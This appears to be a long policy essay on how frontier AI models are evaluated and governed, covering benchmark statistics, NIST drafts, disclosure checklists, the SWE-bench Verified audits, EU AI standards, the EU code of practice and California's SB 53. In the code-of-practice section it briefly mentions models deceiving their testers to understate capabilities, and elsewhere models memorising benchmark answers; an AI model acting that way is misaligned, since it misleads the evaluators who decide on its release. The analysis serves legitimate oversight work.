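A score on 200 questions is uncertain because another 200 might have been easier or harder. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 70%, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 64% to 76%. If the developer had promised extra safeguards at 75%, the evaluator could not tell whether the model's true accuracy was above or below that threshold.

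Small benchmarks make the problem worse. GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has only 198 questions. An evaluator who kept a quarter of them for the final run would have about 50, and a score of 70% on 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and suggests that the absolute size of each group matters more, but with so few questions, using more for tuning leaves fewer for the final score.

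NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announces the February 2026 report AI 800-3, points out that evaluators often fail to say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

If the model gets the same 140 of 200 questions right every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, but its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 64% to 76%. If it instead has a 70% chance of getting each question right, asking every question five times would improve both estimates, because 1,000 answers narrow the interval to roughly 67% to 73%. Real models fall between these two cases. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about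 formal logic. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question.

NIST also demonstrated a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates how hard each question is and how capable each model is. On data from 22 frontier models, it produced scores similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower uncertainty intervals, but it requires more assumptions. Other fields use the technique routinely, but few AI evaluators do. It can also reveal problems with the questions. In GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels assigned by question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

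Even with better statistics, the developer in the example would need an uplift study to learn whether its model helps a novice in a laboratory. Such a study compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary resources such as an internet search. The Network left uplift studies out of its manual, along with attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, the design of new evaluations, and the interpretation of results.

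These omissions are reasonable for a first manual, but company thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern how much a model would help someone develop one. An evaluator could therefore follow every step correctly and still not learn whether a model crosses the company's threshold. The manual covers the tests that are easiest to standardise, and I doubt companies most need outside help with those.

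### NIST's draft, METR's protocol and the public comments

The Network built its manual on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, which NIST announced on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems, including developers and the businesses that use their models. The Network's manual is only for third-party evaluators. It covers elicitation in more depth, but mostly leaves analysing and reporting results to the NIST draft, which has a section on them.

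NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March and does not plan to publish them. In July, the Network was still citing the January text as an initial public draft. A provisional American text had shaped an international manual within six months, which is quick, although a citation is only the first step on the scale of adoption. NIST also wrote partly from inside the field, since its AI centre drew on its own experience of evaluating frontier models with American AI organisations.

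For agents (models that use tools and carry out a task over many steps), the Network refers readers to other texts, including METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* (2024). The protocol is for people who test whether a model has dangerous autonomous capabilities. In its accompanying guidance on elicitation, METR asks them to separate real failures from spurious ones, such as a refusal or clumsy tool use, that a little more work on the model might fix. The protocol suits METR's own research, but a company worried about chemical or biological weapons would also need something else.

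Some commenters on NIST's draft posted their comments themselves, so outsiders can read them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that NIST focused too much on whether a system gets the right answer and too little on whether it does so reliably. The researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

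The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement (they used five per task). They said evaluators should also reword the instructions, introduce faults such as a failed connection, and ask the system how confident it is. A model that always fails the same 60 questions is easier to manage than one that fails a different 60 each time, because its users can learn what to avoid. The researchers also found that wrong answer keys had made some agents look overconfident when their answers were right.

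I think NIST should accept most of this, although five runs cost about five times as much as one, and many third-party evaluators have little money. A cheaper compromise would be to repeat only a sample of the questions, large enough to show whether the failures are stable.

NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asked for changes on behalf of eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance. It drew on the Alliance's attempt to apply the draft when testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas according to race. The Alliance concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation could miss discrimination if nobody had set out to look for it.

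The groups therefore wanted NIST to add tests for discrimination and support new benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and similar fields. They also wanted legal and compliance staff to help set the objectives. Some of their practical points would apply to any evaluation. Manual checks of the data had caught invented content and broken prompts that the automatic scoring missed. The Alliance also worried that a company might retire the model used as a judge, which would break the whole test.

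The groups asked NIST to "require" several things, which a voluntary guide cannot do. But they also asked it to recommend what an organisation should do when an evaluation finds harm, which seems to me the best suggestion in the letter. A tester can learn from these manuals how to produce a sound result but still have no guidance on what to do about it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raised the related issue that insurers, certifiers and other people without technical training increasingly rely on these results.

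NIST has meanwhile moved on to other documents. In August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on a draft about matching evaluation methods to different applications. In November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments, due by 22 February, on a draft about uplift. For anyone concerned with weapons, uplift is the largest gap in the Network's manual.

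One recent benchmark shows why guidance on uplift would help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre (formerly CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. A model's accuracy on expert questions is only indirect evidence of that. Watching novices attempt the work would be more direct, because they might misunderstand a correct answer or fail to notice a wrong one. Scale kept the questions private, as the Network advises, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

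### Checklists for what evaluators disclose

A careful test can still mislead readers if the report leaves out how the evaluator did it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of disclosures to go with evaluation results, either as a separate document or inside the report a company publishes with a model, often called a system card. An audit card covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, evaluators should justify their choices and state assumptions and limitations.

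Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 2 (comprehensive).

| What the report should disclose | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

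The reports scored much better on the test itself than on the conditions around it. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI), which ask companies for more openness, yet all seven scored zero on disclosing selection and payment. The only points for that item went to one report by Cohere and two by Google, so the individual scores do not support blaming the developers for the gap.

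The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that said it had no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues also scored the reports against their own template. The scores describe practice before the template existed, so they cannot show whether anyone has adopted it. They are more useful as a baseline for later reports. Consistency would be worth checking, since the average scores of four Google documents across all items ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

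STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), covers what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including how a test relates to a real threat, how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities and how people performed on the same questions. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They also supplied a three-page template and examples of good reporting, so a company could fill in the gaps in a draft system card without studying the whole standard.

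It is hard to prove from a system card that the company used either checklist. A card that includes human scores may match STREAM because the company followed the checklist, or because its biologists would have included the scores anyway. SecureBio's completed AEF-1 form for Astra is stronger evidence of use. AEF-1 also covers some of the areas where the earlier reports were weakest.

Full disclosure of an evaluation is not always wise. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous chemical, biological and hacking material. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test for later models. These risks don't justify hiding who paid for an evaluation or how many days it took.

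### Inspect, and why software spreads more easily

UK AISI released Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations, in May 2024. A user specifies the test questions, how the model should work on them, and how to score its answers. Inspect then queries the model, handles errors and records what happened. To test a second model, the user can change the model name and run the same code again.

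Inspect covers much of the second half of the Network's manual. Keeping full logs is tedious by hand but takes no effort if the software does it by default. Separating the questions from the scoring is also much easier when the software is designed for it. The first half of the manual is harder to automate, because Inspect will run a test whether or not it measures the right thing.

Several well-known evaluators have adopted Inspect. METR announced that it was moving to Inspect from Vivaria, a platform it had built for itself. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has also adopted it, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses it to run benchmarks. METR's move is the most significant because METR already had a working tool and the staff to maintain it. The Network also recommends Inspect, along with Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore. Britain and Singapore,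 which produced the two packages, both belong to the Network, so its recommendation is less independent than METR's decision.

The sociologist Everett Rogers proposed five attributes that explain why some new practices spread faster than others in *Diffusion of Innovations* (first published in 1962), drawing on cases such as hybrid seed corn in Iowa. People adopt an innovation more readily if they think it is better than what they have (relative advantage), if it fits their existing habits and values (compatibility), and if it is easy to understand (low complexity). It also helps if they can try it on a small scale (trialability) and see the results (observability). For example, a farmer could plant one field with hybrid corn and compare it with the field beside it.

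Inspect does well on nearly all of these. Evaluators already write code, and they can try the package on a small benchmark in an afternoon without asking permission. It saves them from building the same infrastructure themselves, and they can see the logs immediately.

Manuals face more obstacles to adoption. They are easy to try, since an evaluator can follow one step and skip the rest, but their benefit is often invisible. For example, nobody can see the mistaken conclusion that a separate tuning set prevented. NIST's mixed models offer more precision, but they are complex and unfamiliar to most evaluators, so Rogers would expect slow uptake. Checklists are simple, but they offer evaluators little relative advantage, because admitting to a rushed test or an awkward source of income mostly benefits the reader.

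Rogers's five attributes describe how potential adopters perceive a practice, so a practice can have all five without being good. Inspect comes with many public benchmarks, and the Network suggests that evaluators begin by surveying public benchmarks. Busy people will tend to pick from whatever is at hand. The Network also warns that automation favours abilities that machines can score easily over the ones evaluators care about. If many organisations run the same convenient tests with the same code, they may make the same errors, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should. Evaluators who write their own tests are sometimes being stubborn, but they provide some protection against shared errors.

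### SWE-bench, from academic test to industry yardstick

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, had most of the attributes that Rogers described. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, published it in 2023. They collected 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The software then runs the project's tests to see whether the fix works. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

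Developers liked the benchmark because its problems came from real work, its scoring was automatic, and its result was a single percentage that anyone could compare. OpenAI also used it to help track whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI found that some problems in SWE-bench, a test built by outside researchers, were nearly impossible to solve as written, so the test could understate what a model was able to do. It recruited 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the problems. They flagged vague descriptions in about 38% of them, and tests that might reject a valid solution in about 61%. In August 2024, OpenAI and the original researchers released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that had passed the check. The original test had understated the ability of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, by a wide margin: the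 model scored 16% on it and 33% on the new version.

Verified became the version that companies quoted when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and published another audit, which examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

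The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models were failing them. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, which is still a lot for a benchmark named for having been checked by people. A very high score could also be a bad sign, because a model that passes a test that rejects most correct solutions may have been lucky or may have remembered the original programmers' answer.

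The Network's advice would have helped with some of this. Its manual recommends inspecting questions, comparing automatic scores with human judgement and considering whether models have already seen the material. The 2024 review did the first two on a larger scale than most evaluators could manage, and serious errors still got through. Leaked answers were a risk from the beginning because the problems and their solutions were public on GitHub. Private questions would have stayed useful for longer, but outside researchers would have found them harder to check, and the benchmark would probably have spread more slowly.

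OpenAI was in an awkward position because it edited a benchmark on which it was competing and later announced that the benchmark was no longer worth using. I don't think it acted badly, since the flaws were real both times and it published its reasons. But the errors that came to light mostly held scores down, and a developer has most reason to look for errors of that kind. An outside body with its own budget for checking benchmarks might have been as interested in problems that models got right too easily. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, and benchmark publishers could do the same.

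## Standards bodies and certification

Formal standards take years because committees of national delegates have to agree on the text and countries then vote on it, whereas a group of institutes can write an evaluation manual in a few months. Some formal standards gain a legal force that no manual or checklist has.

### From proposal to publication

Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN. A member proposes a standard, and work begins if enough other members support it and offer experts. A working group then drafts the text and revises it in response to comments until there is consensus, which for ISO means that no important group still opposes it on a substantial point. The draft passes the main ballot if two-thirds of the committee's participating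 members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how the committee's work can become part of EU law. The Commission asks for a standard, and JTC 21 drafts it. Anyone interested can comment during a public enquiry, and the national members normally hold a formal vote afterwards. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. National governments and the European Parliament can still object.

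Citation gives companies that follow the standard a "presumption of conformity". If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on quality management, regulators must start by assuming that it meets the AI Act's quality-management duty. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but it has to show that it does. The European Commission specified in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption extends only to the requirements a standard covers, so the software company would still have to meet its other duties, such as those on data.

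### Who writes the text and who pays

Employers, rather than standards bodies, generally pay the experts who draft standards, which favours organisations that can spare a specialist for years of meetings. The EU partly offsets this with grants to four groups that represent other interests. According to the European Commission, it gives an annual average of €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. The total of about €4.2 million a year covers standards on every subject, from toys to lifts, so only part of it goes to AI.

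The money has bought some influence. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors from a distance. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that about 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, and that consumer, union and small-business groups were among those present.

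The share of the experts who work for companies is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, looked at 143 members of JTC 21. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an anonymous summary of its findings, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

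The difference between these figures is smaller than it looks. The Observatory's count puts 45% of the group outside business, and in a group of 143, reclassifying about eight consultants as independents would make that share a majority. Outsiders cannot check whether this explains the difference, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. Headcounts are also a poor guide to influence, since a company with several full-time standards staff can do far more drafting than a charity with one part-time expert.

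Standards written this way come only partly from outsiders. The same meeting can include a trade unionist, who is an outsider, and an engineer helping to write rules for her own employer's work, who is an insider. Even the industry experts may know little about frontier AI, because the AI Act's "high-risk" category covers recruitment, credit scoring, medical devices and much else. A developer of diagnostic software, for example, is an outsider to testing chatbots for bioweapons knowledge.

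Industry drafters probably make a standard easier to adopt, because they know which requirements would be unworkable. They also have a reason to settle for requirements their employers already meet. Companies showed a similar preference when they wrote their frontier safety policies.

### Closed meetings and the Ombudsman's request

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission, which gives JTC 21's standards their legal effect, for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission's digital department answered that it had neither. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

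Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about missing minutes and participant lists. The European Commission pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was part of the standards bodies' code of conduct. Under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent.

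The European Court of Justice overturned the European Commission's refusal to disclose some finished harmonised standards, ruling that the public interest outweighed the copyright in them (Euronews, 2024). The Commission maintains that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It also maintains that releasing those documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

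The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with affiliations and minutes published and consultants required to name their clients. In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not settled whether the public interest extends to documents from the drafting stage. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency from the organisations developing the AI standards, though an Ombudsman cannot force it to comply. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards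 for AI* (2026) announced the request.

The Commission's best argument against the expert-group rules is that they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Staff from every AI company would fail that test, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a reason to let company staff take part, but not to keep their identities from the public. Whether to publish minutes is a harder question, because delegates may compromise less readily if their employers' competitors can read what they conceded. Publishing each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients would reveal much less about the negotiations and would settle the argument over headcounts.

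### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Staff wrote it after public workshops and several rounds of comments, without a ballot of national standards bodies. Organisations may use as much of the framework as they like, and it does not involve certification.

NIST grouped the work of managing AI risk under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could hurt, "measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. A bank introducing a loan chatbot might appoint someone to take responsibility for it, list the ways it could mislead customers, test for those, and then fix or withdraw it.

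NIST's AI Risk Management Framework deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. That makes it suitable for almost any organisation, but a frontier developer could work through all four of its functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and still set its threshold for bioweapons assistance wherever it liked. In this respect the framework is less strict than a responsible scaling policy, in which the developer must at least name a limit.

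NIST keeps no register of who uses its framework, so the number of organisations using it is hard to know. In a survey, "we use it" could mean almost any level of adoption. Microsoft organised much of its 2024 report on responsible AI around the framework's four headings, which is good evidence that the vocabulary has spread but weaker evidence that staff follow the framework in their daily work. A contract that required a supplier to follow it, and let the customer check, would be more convincing evidence.

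State legislators have given companies another reason to cite NIST's framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, and a Texas law of 2025 both offered some legal protection to companies that follow it or a comparable one. This is a mild form of DiMaggio and Powell's coercive pressure, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to document compliance whether or not its engineers find the framework useful.

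NIST can revise its AI Risk Management Framework without the agreement of other countries, so a government can push through political changes to it much more easily than to an ISO standard. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what an auditor checks

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate covering four of its services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

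The auditor usually begins by reading the company's AI policy, its list of responsibilities, its method for assessing risks and its reasons for leaving out any of the standard's suggested controls. On a second visit, the auditor checks whether staff do what these documents describe. This involves interviewing people and sampling records, such as the risk assessment for a particular product and the minutes of the meeting where managers reviewed it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year. The company chooses and pays the certification body, though an accreditation body supervises its work.

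A certification audit does not require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer decides its model is safe to release because it scored 70% on a biology benchmark, below the company's limit of 75%. The auditor can confirm that the company had a procedure, that the right person signed the form and that someone recorded the score. The audit does not cover whether 75% is a sensible limit or whether a better prompt would have raised the score to 85%. A certified company could therefore follow all its procedures and still release a model that helps a novice make a weapon.

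A certified company has reached the last step on the six-step scale of adoption, checking by someone else, but may have skipped the fifth, in which a result changes a decision. A company that skipped it is in much the same position as Meyer and Rowan's hospitals. Corporate customers can still learn from the certificate that somebody is responsible for AI risk and that records exist, which helps when something goes wrong. But companies that show it to the public as evidence that a model is safe are claiming more than the auditor examined.

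The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include losing a contract, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on individuals and society, but a company can organise its whole system around its own objectives and still meet the standard. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate one.

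### The AI Act's late standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, to write the Act's standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. A revised request in June 2025 extended it to August, which they also missed, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated in October 2026.

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. At the Copenhagen meeting that November, the Commission again stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

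By then the standards bodies had agreed to shortcuts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the draft would skip the formal vote, and any comments would be left for the next version. The two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

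On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, the first harmonised standard, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. Providers who follow EN 18286 are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The other standards were still in development when the Parliament updated its timeline.

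The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment's recitals list late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement.

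Companies that send experts to JTC 21 therefore got extra time partly because JTC 21 was slow. This gave them an incentive to delay, although there is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and unclear drafts and a new subject are enough to explain the slow progress. The new dates weaken that incentive because they are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards appear. If the committee is late again, companies will have to meet the duties without the presumption of conformity, so they have a reason to want it to finish.

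Under the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Nobody has started work on a standard for frontier models, which is the more important gap for their developers. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose AI. It directs developers to the code of practice, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity.

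### Drafting time and the pace of AI

Three years and five months passed between the Commission's first request and the citation of EN 18286. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4 at the start of that period, GPT-4o by the middle of 2024 and Astra by the end. During that time, responsible scaling policies spread, Anthropic retreated from its central promise, and SWE-bench Verified gained and then lost prominence.

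Three and a half years is quick for a European standard. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules to cut the average drafting time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models at the end of 2026 and drafting took four years, the standard would be finished at the end of 2030. Any benchmark or numerical threshold in the first draft would almost certainly be useless by then.

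Slow drafting is better suited to requirements that change little from one model to the next, such as giving someone the authority to stop a release, recording who approved it and giving staff a way to report problems. A company that has built its procedures around these requirements would not welcome a new version every six months. Benchmarks and elicitation methods belong in documents that their authors can replace quickly, such as NIST's AI 800-2 or the Network's manual. A standard could require a company to use a current method and justify its choice without naming the method.

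Consensus also matters more when a text has legal effects. If a harmonised standard is flawed, regulators must still initially presume that a company following it complies with the law, when it may not. Several rounds of comments give small firms, unions and consumer groups a chance to find mistakes and object to weak requirements, and make it harder for a single government or company to rewrite the text. The October 2025 shortcuts removed some of this protection, because objections raised during the enquiry can now be left unresolved until after publication, when companies may already be relying on the flawed version.

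This defence of slowness depends on who can keep taking part. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process are among the main difficulties for the consumer, union and environmental groups it funds, whereas four years of meetings cost a large company very little. If ANEC or ETUC has to drop out halfway, the extra time mostly helps the companies that stay. The Commission's October proposal would strengthen the standards bodies' duty to include civil society, academics and small firms, and would make standards written under EU law free to read. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it.

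## Codes of practice and state laws

The European Commission directs frontier developers to a code of practice because no harmonised standard exists for their models. Signing is voluntary, and the code describes one way to meet the legal duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on developers. California's frontier AI law instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Companies lobbied over both the code and the California law.

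### How the European code took shape

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), plus any smaller model that the Commission's AI Office designates as a systemic risk. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared nine sets of frontier AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They point out that the Act doesn't detail how to comply. Legislators left that to the code of practice because generative AI was so new.

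Three chairs and six vice-chairs led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, the part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) that deals with severe risks. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group, and Anka Reuel of Stanford was a vice-chair of another. In a statement, the nine describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the statement beside the text.

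The chairs published three drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice before the final version of 10 July 2025. The first draft committed signatories to independent expert testing by the AI Office and third-party evaluators before they released a high-risk model, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. By the third draft, the chairs had dropped the key performance indicators, which could have given outsiders a way to measure each commitment, and had tightened the reporting commitments instead (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

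Companies had good access to the drafters. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced dedicated workshops for model providers and national governments, on top of the meetings open to everyone. The chairs also planned sessions for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

The most heated argument was over outside evaluators. Companies said that requiring them went beyond the Act, and Bengio answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies had a point about the law, because the Act allows internal or external evaluation and the code favours external evaluation. But a company that dislikes the code can prove compliance with the Act in another way. The chairs kept the requirement and added two exemptions.

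### What the code asks of evaluations

Signatories must set risk tiers for each systemic risk. Excerpts in METR's survey of company policies show that the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer therefore always has a next threshold to watch for. This requirement is close to Anthropic's promise to define tests in advance, which the company withdrew in March 2025, a few months before it signed the code.

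The code also covers capability elicitation, the element that METR found least often in company policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, keep the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities low, and guard against a model that deceives its testers. Developers must also match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. If a criminal group could fine-tune it or connect it to laboratory software, the evaluators should try that too.

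Independent external evaluators must then test the model, unless it is as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and it gives developers little reason to help the supply of evaluators grow.

Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

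### Who signed and what the Commission can now do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

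xAI could do this because the code has three separate chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety, and the European Commission describes the third as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI's choice is odd at first sight, since the chapter demands state-of-the-art elicitation and METR found no elicitation commitment in xAI's published policy months later. This does not establish a breach, because xAI may have sent the AI Office a fuller document. It does suggest that signing cost less than complying with the copyright rules would have.

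The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code. Its duties have applied since August 2025, though nobody could enforce them for the first year, and companies that haven't signed the code must find another way to show that they meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 a signatory that ignored the code risked embarrassment, but now the AI Office can use the code as a list of things to check.

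### California's SB 53

California's law grew out of a failed bill, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts, he then convened a group of experts, who produced the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They put transparency first and also proposed third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

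Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law that September and has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, safeguards and security, and explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. This gives documents such as NIST's a small role in the law, though a developer could still explain that it makes very little use of them.

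The law's other main parts let companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protect whistleblowers, and allow the attorney general to seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date. In 2024 that would only have been a broken promise, but now it could cost the developer up to $1 million. If the framework had said that the developer "may" run the test, skipping it would not have broken a promise. The law therefore makes companies' promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

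In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its responsible scaling policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped that policy's central commitment to pause. Nothing shows that SB 53 caused the change, but a company with two such documents can put its ambitions in the voluntary one, which the attorney general does not enforce.

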